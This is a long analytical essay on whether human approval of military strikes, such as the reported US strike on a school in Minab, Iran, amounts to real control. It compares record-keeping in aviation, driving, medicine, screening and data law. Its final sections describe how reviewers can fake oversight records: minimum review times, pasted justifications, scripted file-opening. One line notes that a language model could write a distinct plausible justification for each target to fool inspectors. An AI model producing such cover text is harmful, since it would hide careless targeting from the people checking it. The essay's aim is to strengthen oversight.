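In a report dated 14 September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians on the same day as the Minab strike, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

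The Minab finding depends on what American officers had in mind. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the UN mission's conclusion that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, so it reached this conclusion without the government's answers.

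According to Reuters, the mission also said that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. This error differs from an outdated building label. A claim about where a commander is on a given morning needs a recent report to support it, and if planners relied on such a claim, the targeting file should contain that report. Planners could have made both mistakes, for instance by expecting the commander at the base and attacking every building listed as part of it.

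Some lawyers found the mission's reasoning weak, as in *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026). Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" fits awkwardly with a precise strike on a particular building.

Just Security had separated three questions that people often run together:

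- **Did the strike break the law of war?** Probably, because the school was a civilian building. The US position is that a reasonable, good-faith belief in a lawful target is enough. But failing to check a fixed building against easily available pictures would be a separate breach of the duty of precaution.
- **Was it a war crime?** Probably not under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. Negligence, even gross negligence, falls short.
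- **Could anyone face trial?** The most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under American military law, which covers negligence but requires prosecutors to tie the failure to a particular person.

CNN's later report on the warnings makes the second answer less certain, because someone who dismisses a warning knows about a risk. But a warning that the data is old is weaker evidence of knowledge than a warning that the building is a school, and the only specific warning in the public accounts is the 2019 note, which commanders apparently never saw. Human Rights Watch says the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", which could be right even if no court ever convicts anyone.

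### Which indicators would have flagged the school

Recording the age of the data would have helped only if staff recorded the right date. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Bloomberg found that a picture from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so the imagery may have been recent enough to reveal the school if someone had looked at it closely. The date of the last review could have been even more misleading, because Kaine writes that staff kept revalidating the building as a military target. An inspector needs to know when somebody last compared the label with a picture, and which picture they used.

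If someone dismissed a warning about the school, the same warning may have appeared on hundreds of other targets. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 targets includes five former military buildings that civilians now use, and all five carry a warning about old data. If 500 targets carry that warning, only 1% of them are in civilian use, and a hurried commander may treat the warning as noise. If only 50 carry it, 10% are in civilian use.

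Even the longer list could have been manageable. At half an hour per target, 25 analysts could recheck 500 targets in one ten-hour day. The United States was choosing when to start the war and the school wasn't going to move, so it is harder to argue that checking was not feasible, although the order for an extensive assault reportedly came only in the last days of February.

**Review time per target** would probably have revealed little about this building, because an officer could have spent an hour on a file that described a naval facility and found nothing to question. A lawyer's signature has the same weakness. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the error. Review time would have been more useful for judging the whole list, because it would have shown whether staff had time to look beyond the files.

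The most specific indicators were disagreements between sources. Some targeting experts now want automatic comparison with public maps, which could have sent the building to a human reviewer. The analyst's note was an even better indicator, because a trained person had already identified the problem. A rule against striking a target while an analyst's objection is unresolved would have stopped the strike, provided the objection reached the database. According to Just Security, an outdated map reportedly contributed to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, so the danger was already known.

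US doctrine required current data, but target vetting, the separate process for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional. It is unclear whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

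The clearest reported change since the strike is to Maven, the Palantir software that Central Command uses. Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a move in the same direction. The new functions might well have caught the Minab entry, but they may also encourage staff to treat any target without a flag as cleared. Testers could plant known outdated entries and count how many the software catches, and how many of the rest people catch.

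### Which records exist, and who has seen them

Outsiders have seen almost none of the records that would show how people made the decision:

| Record | Does it exist? | Who has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures of the site over the years | Yes, from commercial companies | Anyone who looks |
| Database entry and its history of reviews | Almost certainly | Pentagon staff and probably the investigators |
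| The analyst's 2019 note | Yes, according to press reports | Probably the investigators; the public has only descriptions |
| Warnings for this target, and who bypassed them | Warnings existed, according to CNN's sources; a log of each bypass is plausible | Unknown |
| Time each reviewer spent on the file | Possibly, if the platform stored when people opened and approved it | No outsider, as far as is known |
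| Interviews with those involved | Yes | Investigators and a few officers at Central Command |
| Full DIA damage assessment | Not as of early July | – |
| Investigation report | Yes, nearly finished for months by September | Pentagon officials, some of whom described it to Bloomberg |

The restrictions apply inside the armed forces too. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

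Congress has had little more success in public. In July, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Eleven days later, Senator Tim Kaine asked the defence secretary why the school had stayed on the list, what procedure analysts have for raising concerns, and who still had to sign off the report. The UN mission can publish findings but cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*).

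### What "a human approved it" settles

People seem to have approved the Minab target several times. Analysts listed the building, others revalidated it, and somebody at Central Command put it in the plan for the first day. Because people chose where the Tomahawks would strike, the missiles were not acting as autonomous weapons, and the duty to verify the target lay with particular officers and commanders, whose names should be on file.

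It does not settle what those people knew or could have done. The first warehouse officer asked for new footage when the video was nine hours old. At Minab the data was years old, and the reported warnings should have prompted the same request. But if senior officials had already waived the rechecks for the whole list, the officer who approved this target may never have seen a warning and so would have lacked knowledge. An officer who saw the warning but had orders to carry on would have lacked the power to change the outcome. An officer who was free to stop and approved anyway had control and used it badly. The approval would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a record of what was on the officer's screen and of any order to skip the rechecks.

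## What do aviation, cars, medicine and data law teach about recording human oversight?

For decades, airliners have carried something close to the record that was missing at Minab, and other civilian fields have developed their own ways to document what people did alongside a machine. Some of these records have settled hard questions about what a crew understood, while others have produced numbers that appeared to measure safety or care but didn't.

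### Flight recorders and inquiries that don't assign blame

A large airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and the pilots' control movements. US rules require recent airliners to record at least 88 such measurements. The cockpit voice recorder picks up speech, radio calls and warning sounds. Many older models keep only two hours, so a crew that forgets to cut the power after an incident can lose the recording. This happened in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet that then landed safely.

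Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, governs who reads the recorders after an accident. The state where the accident happened leads the inquiry, and the states that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings about blame must be separate. Investigators may not release cockpit voice recordings for other uses unless the competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

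The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows what the two recorders can establish together. Ice blocked the Airbus's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane fell into the sea within about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The data showed that the pilot flying had pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. On the voice recording, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Investigators could therefore say that the warning had sounded and that the crew's words and actions gave no sign that they had understood it.

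But the data recorder hadn't stored the speed shown on the instruments on the right, where the pilot flying sat. French investigators recommended recording the displays on both sides and adding a camera that films the instrument panel. Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras. The Vincennes tapes had a similar gap for the senior officers' consoles.

Aviation's separation of safety inquiries from blame may be harder to apply to weapons. Pilots speak more freely if an inquiry can't punish them, and so might targeting officers. But the Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute grave breaches such as wilful killing, so no government could promise that strike records would never reach a court. One possible answer is to run two parallel inquiries, as the US Air Force does after many of its crashes, with a confidential safety board and a separate legal board whose report the public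 can read.

Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights to find events such as approaches flown too fast. International standards require these programmes for larger aircraft and do not allow them to be used to punish pilots. Because the programmes cover thousands of flights that ended well, they offer a working model for reviewing a random sample of strikes, which civilian harm investigations lack.

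Annex 13 does not cover military aircraft or weapons, so the inquiry into flight 752 could comply with the annex while Iran kept the missile unit's records.

### Who was driving?

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the system can't continue, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a manoeuvre to stop safely.

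Each car must carry a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It stores the date and time whenever the automated driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also stores the reason for events such as a takeover request. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares the recorder to an aircraft's black box. The regulation also requires protection against tampering.

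National law decides who may read the data. In Germany, traffic authorities can demand it, as can anyone who needs it to claim damages after a crash. Relatives of people killed in a strike generally have no comparable right. The UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, accepted that the data could help settle liability but agreed this wasn't the recorder's main purpose. The group later moved its guidance on recorders into the annexes of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, according to its minutes, and Sweden asked whether Regulation 157 would follow. Few cars have automated driving systems, so there is little public experience of how well the recordings withstand challenge in a dispute.

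Weapons could use this kind of log almost unchanged. A published list of mode changes and firing prompts would show whether the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode, which is unclear from the public evidence.

A log of who was in control can still mislead. In 2022 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A log read only at the moment of impact would show the human as the driver. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules deal with this by covering crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A weapon log needs a similar window, or a system that hands control to a person one second before firing will appear to have been under human control.

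### Why California dropped disengagement reports

California tried to judge self-driving cars by counting how often humans had to step in. Companies testing the cars had to report every year how many miles the cars drove in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode was disengaged. Journalists and companies used the reports to calculate miles per disengagement, and treated a high figure as a sign of a safe car.

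Suppose two companies each test for 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they take over 20 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over twice. The second company records ten times as many miles per takeover, although the first has more careful drivers and may have the better car. Companies also tested on different roads, and a mile on an empty highway is easier than one in central San Francisco.

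Even official descriptions of what counted as a disengagement differ. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes it as a failure of the technology or a takeover that safety required, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company could presumably have chosen either reading. The reports also covered only vehicles under testing permits, while Waymo was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California by September 2025.

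California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and ended them in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the replacements, which include system failures, hard braking, vehicles stuck in traffic and total miles. These have tighter definitions. For example, a hard-braking event means slowing by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Test drivers' takeovers count only if they respond to a system failure.

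This is probably a better measure of the car, but it gives regulators less information about the driver. The figures may no longer include cases where a test driver takes over because she distrusts a manoeuvre, if nothing has malfunctioned. The industry lobbied for this change because it considered the old reports burdensome. If an armed force adopted the same rule, it would record refusals only when the targeting software had malfunctioned. It would not record cases where the software recommended the wrong building with high confidence and a person noticed and refused.

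California also learned to be wary of relying on companies to supply evidence. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by the company Cruise, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the part that showed the dragging.

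### What hospital reviewers found behind the override rates

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous combinations of drugs and unusual doses. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. In targeting, the roles are reversed, with software proposing and a person able to object. The closest military parallel to a drug alert is the repeated warning about old intelligence that officials reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike.

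Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The studies also asked reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, to decide from guidelines and patients' records whether the overrides were appropriate:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
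|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The override rate is a very poor measure of doctors' judgment, as expected from the arithmetic on careful and careless reviewers. Among hospitals where doctors overrode nine alerts in ten, the overrides were mostly appropriate in some and mostly inappropriate in others. All five of the studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

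Clinicians override targeted alerts less often. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of alerts that appeared only for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. But the rate for this one alert ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, so setting the same acceptable override rate for every unit would make little sense.

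A high proportion of appropriate responses can also hide poor attention. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse examined 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul and judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and the doctors overrode 15 of them. Someone who ignored all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right about the other 354, or 92.7%, which is slightly higher than the doctors' rate.

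The log was also unreliable. In an earlier study, the same team had counted overrides from log data and found a rate of 61.9%. When the team read the patients' records, the rate was 92.9%, partly because doctors often deleted an order after an alert and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the team had picked alerts that doctors often override and the hospital had changed its drug database. But of the 182 alerts in the sample that the log counted as accepted, at least 155 were overrides. A targeting log could mislead in the same way if an officer refuses a target on Monday and a colleague approves it on Tuesday under a new number.

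Reviewers don't always agree about whether a doctor's response to an alert was appropriate. Kappa measures their agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The studies that Poly and colleagues collected reported values from 0.79 to 0.97, but Park's panel reached only 0.28 on the doctors' responses before discussing the cases. The Seoul software didn't ask doctors why they overrode an alert, which may have made their decisions harder to judge. Asking for a reason helps only if people give one, and in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no documented reason.

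Medicine's method of reviewing overridden alerts is worth copying even where its override rates don't apply to weapons. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers judged a random sample of 300 overrides from patients' records without knowing how often each doctor overrode alerts. Reviewers in a targeting cell could judge bypassed warnings the same way. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert, and a reviewer can check it against the patient's later tests. If an officer bypasses a warning with the words "rechecked against new imagery", a reviewer can check that against the access log.

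### False guns in real luggage

Airports have tested screeners' attention during real work for more than two decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who flag the item get a message that it was false, and those who miss it are notified. The system stores each result, so supervisors can calculate each screener's detection rate and see which threats people miss. Regulators can use the results too, but authorities rarely publish them because smugglers could learn what gets through.

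This is the seeded test from the warehouse example in routine use, and it needs many trials to give a precise result. A screener who finds 40 of 50 fake items scores 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If they find 400 of 500, the range narrows to 76–83%.

The tests also change the work they measure. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Adding false guns makes guns more common, which probably keeps screeners alert, but their scores may then overstate how well they perform on a day without tests. The images also test only what happens at the screen. In 2015 undercover investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had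 worked with projected threats for years.

Seeding a targeting queue with false targets would be more dangerous, since an officer who fails the test has approved a strike. The software would have to withdraw the false target before any order reached a weapon, and if it failed to, people could die. A safer version could plant a fault, such as footage with an old date, in a file that needs several further approvals. Realistic faults are also harder to invent than a picture of a gun is to draw, because the mistakes that matter, like the school still labelled as part of a base, are often ones nobody has thought of.

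### The legal test for a token human

European data law distinguishes real from nominal human involvement, and courts have applied the distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, much as doctors at one American insurer reportedly signed off on claim denials in seconds.

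The EU's data protection authorities ruled that out in guidelines in 2018. Under these guidelines, human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture": the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. When organisations assess a system's risks, they should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has gone into more detail. It consulted on a draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final guidance that July. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* describes four chapters, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. In the final version, the regulator expects reviewers to weigh relevant factors that the algorithm didn't take into account,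 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An officer who checked a target only against the file that the software assembled would fail that test, even after an hour of reading, while one who asked for new drone footage would probably pass.

Two rulings show how judges use such tests. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on the case of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the review was little more than symbolic, partly because nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. Uber lost because it had to show that the review was real and couldn't. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision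 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a target rating would count as the decision if officers nearly always followed it, regardless of who signed afterwards.

Data protection authorities can enter premises and demand files, which helps them enforce these tests. But the GDPR does not cover national security activities, so no authority could use it to inspect a strike cell.

### What the EU AI Act will log

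The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. *Article 26* requires organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

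Most of these duties concern what the overseer can do, so an inspector checking Article 14 would find the interface easier to examine than the person. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this difficulty.

The most specific rule covers software that identifies people from faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police and border work where they consider it disproportionate. *Article 12* requires the log to contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the image or other data that produced the match, and the names of the people who verified it. It doesn't require a record of what the verifiers looked at or how long they spent, so the log would be complete even if both confirmed a face as carelessly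 as the second warehouse officer confirmed his target.

These provisions don't apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

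The act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording that Verfassungsblog quotes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the lawmakers' reason, that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. Because of the word "exclusively", a face-recognition product used by both an army and a police force would fall under the act when the police use it. A manufacturer might therefore build the logging into every copy, but the army would have no duty under the act to switch it on.

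### Four conditions that are weaker in war

These methods depend on people cooperating with the recording, frequent feedback about who was right, someone independent of the people recorded to read the records, and an interest in safety shared by everyone involved.

| Setting | Cooperative operator | Frequent feedback | Independent reader | Shared interest in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Usually | Yes, from routine flight data | Yes, state investigators | Strong |
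| Cars | Partly; companies compete on the figures | Yes, from millions of miles | Regulators, though companies supply the data | Fairly strong |
| Medicine | Usually | Often, from tests and patients' recovery | Usually researchers or colleagues | Strong |
| Airport screening | Usually | Yes, after each false image | Regulators, mostly in secret | Strong |
| Data law | Often not | Rare, mainly through complaints | Yes, regulators and courts | Weak |
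| War | Rarely towards outsiders | Rare and unreliable | Rarely | Strong only for a force's own side |

Incidents in war differ on these counts. When a crew shoots down a friendly jet, its commanders want to know why, the error is obvious within hours, and the dead belong to the force that holds the records. This probably helps explain why the inquiries into friendly fire and the Vincennes had better data than most inquiries into bombed houses. Aviation's approach suits such cases and training exercises.

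Strikes on people on the opposing side look more like the disputes in data law. The organisation gains from fast approvals, the people harmed are outsiders, and errors may never be discovered. Uber had to produce evidence of real review or risk losing in court. The drivers could bring that case because they knew which company had dismissed them. Barakat, who survived the strike near Barisha, had no comparable information about the software's part in it when the military rejected his claim.

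## How can control be made to look real on paper?

An armed force that had to prove its reviews were real, as Uber did in court, could either review its targets properly or just produce whatever inspectors count, and the second is usually easier.

### When inspectors start counting

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once someone uses it to judge people. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to steer the economy.

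The odds formula from the warehouse log shows how this would happen to decision times. Suppose that 90% of real reviewers and 30% of nominal ones spend more than a minute on a target. A review longer than a minute then triples the odds that the review was real. If the armed force makes a minute compulsory, the nominal reviewers wait, nearly everyone takes that long, and the ratio of the two percentages falls to about 1. The rule may still do some good, since some officers with a minute to fill will look at the video, but inspectors can no longer treat a long review as evidence of a real one.

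An expected override rate can also penalise careful people. Suppose inspectors become suspicious of any unit that refuses fewer than 5% of the software's recommendations. A careless reviewer with 1,000 targets can reject the 50 least important and approve the rest unread. If the software improves and only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches all 10 must also refuse 40 correct ones to avoid suspicion.

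Required forms encourage officers to paste text. If officers must explain why they expect no civilians near a target, they can reuse one well-written paragraph for a whole district. Inspectors can search for repeated wording, but a language model can write a different plausible explanation for every target. An explanation is better evidence if it contains a fact that inspectors can check against another record, such as the time of a drone pass that should also appear in the flight log.

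An armed force can easily satisfy a rule that every attack must have a named responsible officer by naming someone who has no power to refuse. It can also choose which decision to count as human control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. Similarly, an armed force could say that the commander who approved a target list days earlier was the human in the loop for every strike on it.

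### The 1.2-second denials at Cigna

A well-documented civilian case comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. Software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

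According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said, "We literally click and submit."

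Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former executive said that some colleagues doubted whether such quick denials were legal, but that the legal department had approved the idea.

One of the denials concerned a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A company document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

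Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and only matches codes, and that doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Patients have already received the treatment by the time a claim is reviewed, and their doctors can resubmit the bill with a corrected code. The company says it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims, and that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match.

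The 94% is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid most of them without involving a doctor. The 94% therefore describes the software. To judge the doctors, an outsider would need to know how often they paid a claim marked for denial, and neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives that number.

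Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's reading of that promise, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the doctors did.

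Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that it had handled their bills. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that the company had no such letters for these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Relatives of people killed in a strike would face the same difficulty if they had to prove that software had picked the target.

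In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By 24 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its staff were giving testimony that would also be used in a parallel case in Connecticut. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The 1.2-second figure is better supported than the 20 seconds that an officer reported for Lavender's targets, because it comes from the organisation's own documents and the patients' lawyers can question the people behind it.

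### The nearest human takes the blame

A signature also affects who is held responsible for a mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can blame an accident on someone who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

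One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident.

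Certification can make it likely in advance that the operator will be blamed for a failure. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, by that standard only the pilot can be at fault. A missile defence that passes its tests because it gives the crew eight seconds to cancel a shot would put the crew in the same position.

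In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She had reportedly been watching a video on her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

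Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, and she accepts that they don't always work this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of a fault apart from patients' complaints of pain, and the public learned of the accidents only after investigators had traced the cause.

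Strikes on civilians often end with nobody blamed. The Pentagon punished no one for the Kabul strike. When the dead are foreigners and the armed force investigates itself, the named officer may take no blame and serve mainly as proof that a human made the decision.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that proof of human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, which tempts agencies to add a token human. Fourteen rely on people's freedom to overrule the program, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

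Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges do depart from an algorithm's advice, but often by detaining people it recommended for release.

His second objection is that a rule people can't carry out makes a flawed program look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, arguing that judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Assurances that a human will always make the final decision on a target can have the same effect, because they address objections to the software without showing that the human catches its errors.

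Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. An armed force could meet the first requirement through realistic trials, but it would resist publishing the results.

His argument is somewhat weaker for weapons. Most of his evidence comes from courts, police and laboratories, and it isn't uniform, since child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania did override many of their program's errors. The second objection also assumes that governments would hesitate to use the software if they couldn't point to a human, but an army at war might use it anyway.

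Others think the rules can be repaired. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, agrees that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality of involvement and encourages officials to add a person for show. But he wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, with a baseline test and controls at several stages. He thinks the Pentagon already does much of this, but in a disjointed way. A Just Security article likewise argues that states should specify where, when and by whom judgment is exercised, and expect less of operators, who in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

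Examining earlier decisions as well would help prevent gaming, because some of them are hard to fake. For example, inspectors can compare a commander's limit on the area of an attack with where the weapon struck. But extra stages also add signatures, and at Minab several people revalidated the same wrong label.

### Deception and drift

Some empty records are fraudulent. An officer may backdate a check, or a commander may tell staff to refuse a few targets before an inspection. Probably more often, nobody means to deceive. The software is usually right, the queue gets longer, each officer shortens the check a little, and new staff learn the shortened check as the normal one.

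Deception and drift can both produce short reviews, few refusals and repeated text, but changes over time may help to distinguish them. Suppose a cell's workload rises from 20 targets a day to 100 while its average review falls from ten minutes to two. The total stays at 200 minutes a day, which suggests that the same people are dividing the same hours among more targets. If reviews must last at least 60 seconds and nearly all of them last between 61 and 65, officers are probably waiting for the minute to pass. This doesn't prove deception, because a screen that locks the approval button for a minute would produce the same pattern among honest officers who had finished reading.

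If the former executive is right about the Cigna case, managers designed the quick sign-off and lawyers cleared it, so an investigator looking for a dishonest or overworked doctor would miss the cause.

The cause doesn't change whether a human controlled a particular strike, but it does affect the remedy. A cell that has drifted needs more staff or fewer targets, and punishing its officers would teach others to hide the problem.

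### Countermeasures and how to game them

Checking several indicators together makes a review harder to fake, because the records have to agree. An officer can wait a minute before approving, but the access log will show that no file was open. The benefit depends on the indicators being independent. Three independent indicators that each triple the odds of a real review together multiply them by 27. If all three come from one habit, such as clicking through every tab, they still only triple the odds. Extra indicators also cause false alarms. If ten independent indicators each flag 5% of careful reviewers by chance, about 40% of careful reviewers get at least one flag. A unit that knows which indicators are checked could write a script to open every file. Inspectors could keep changing the indicators, but then officers wouldn't know what standard they had to meet.

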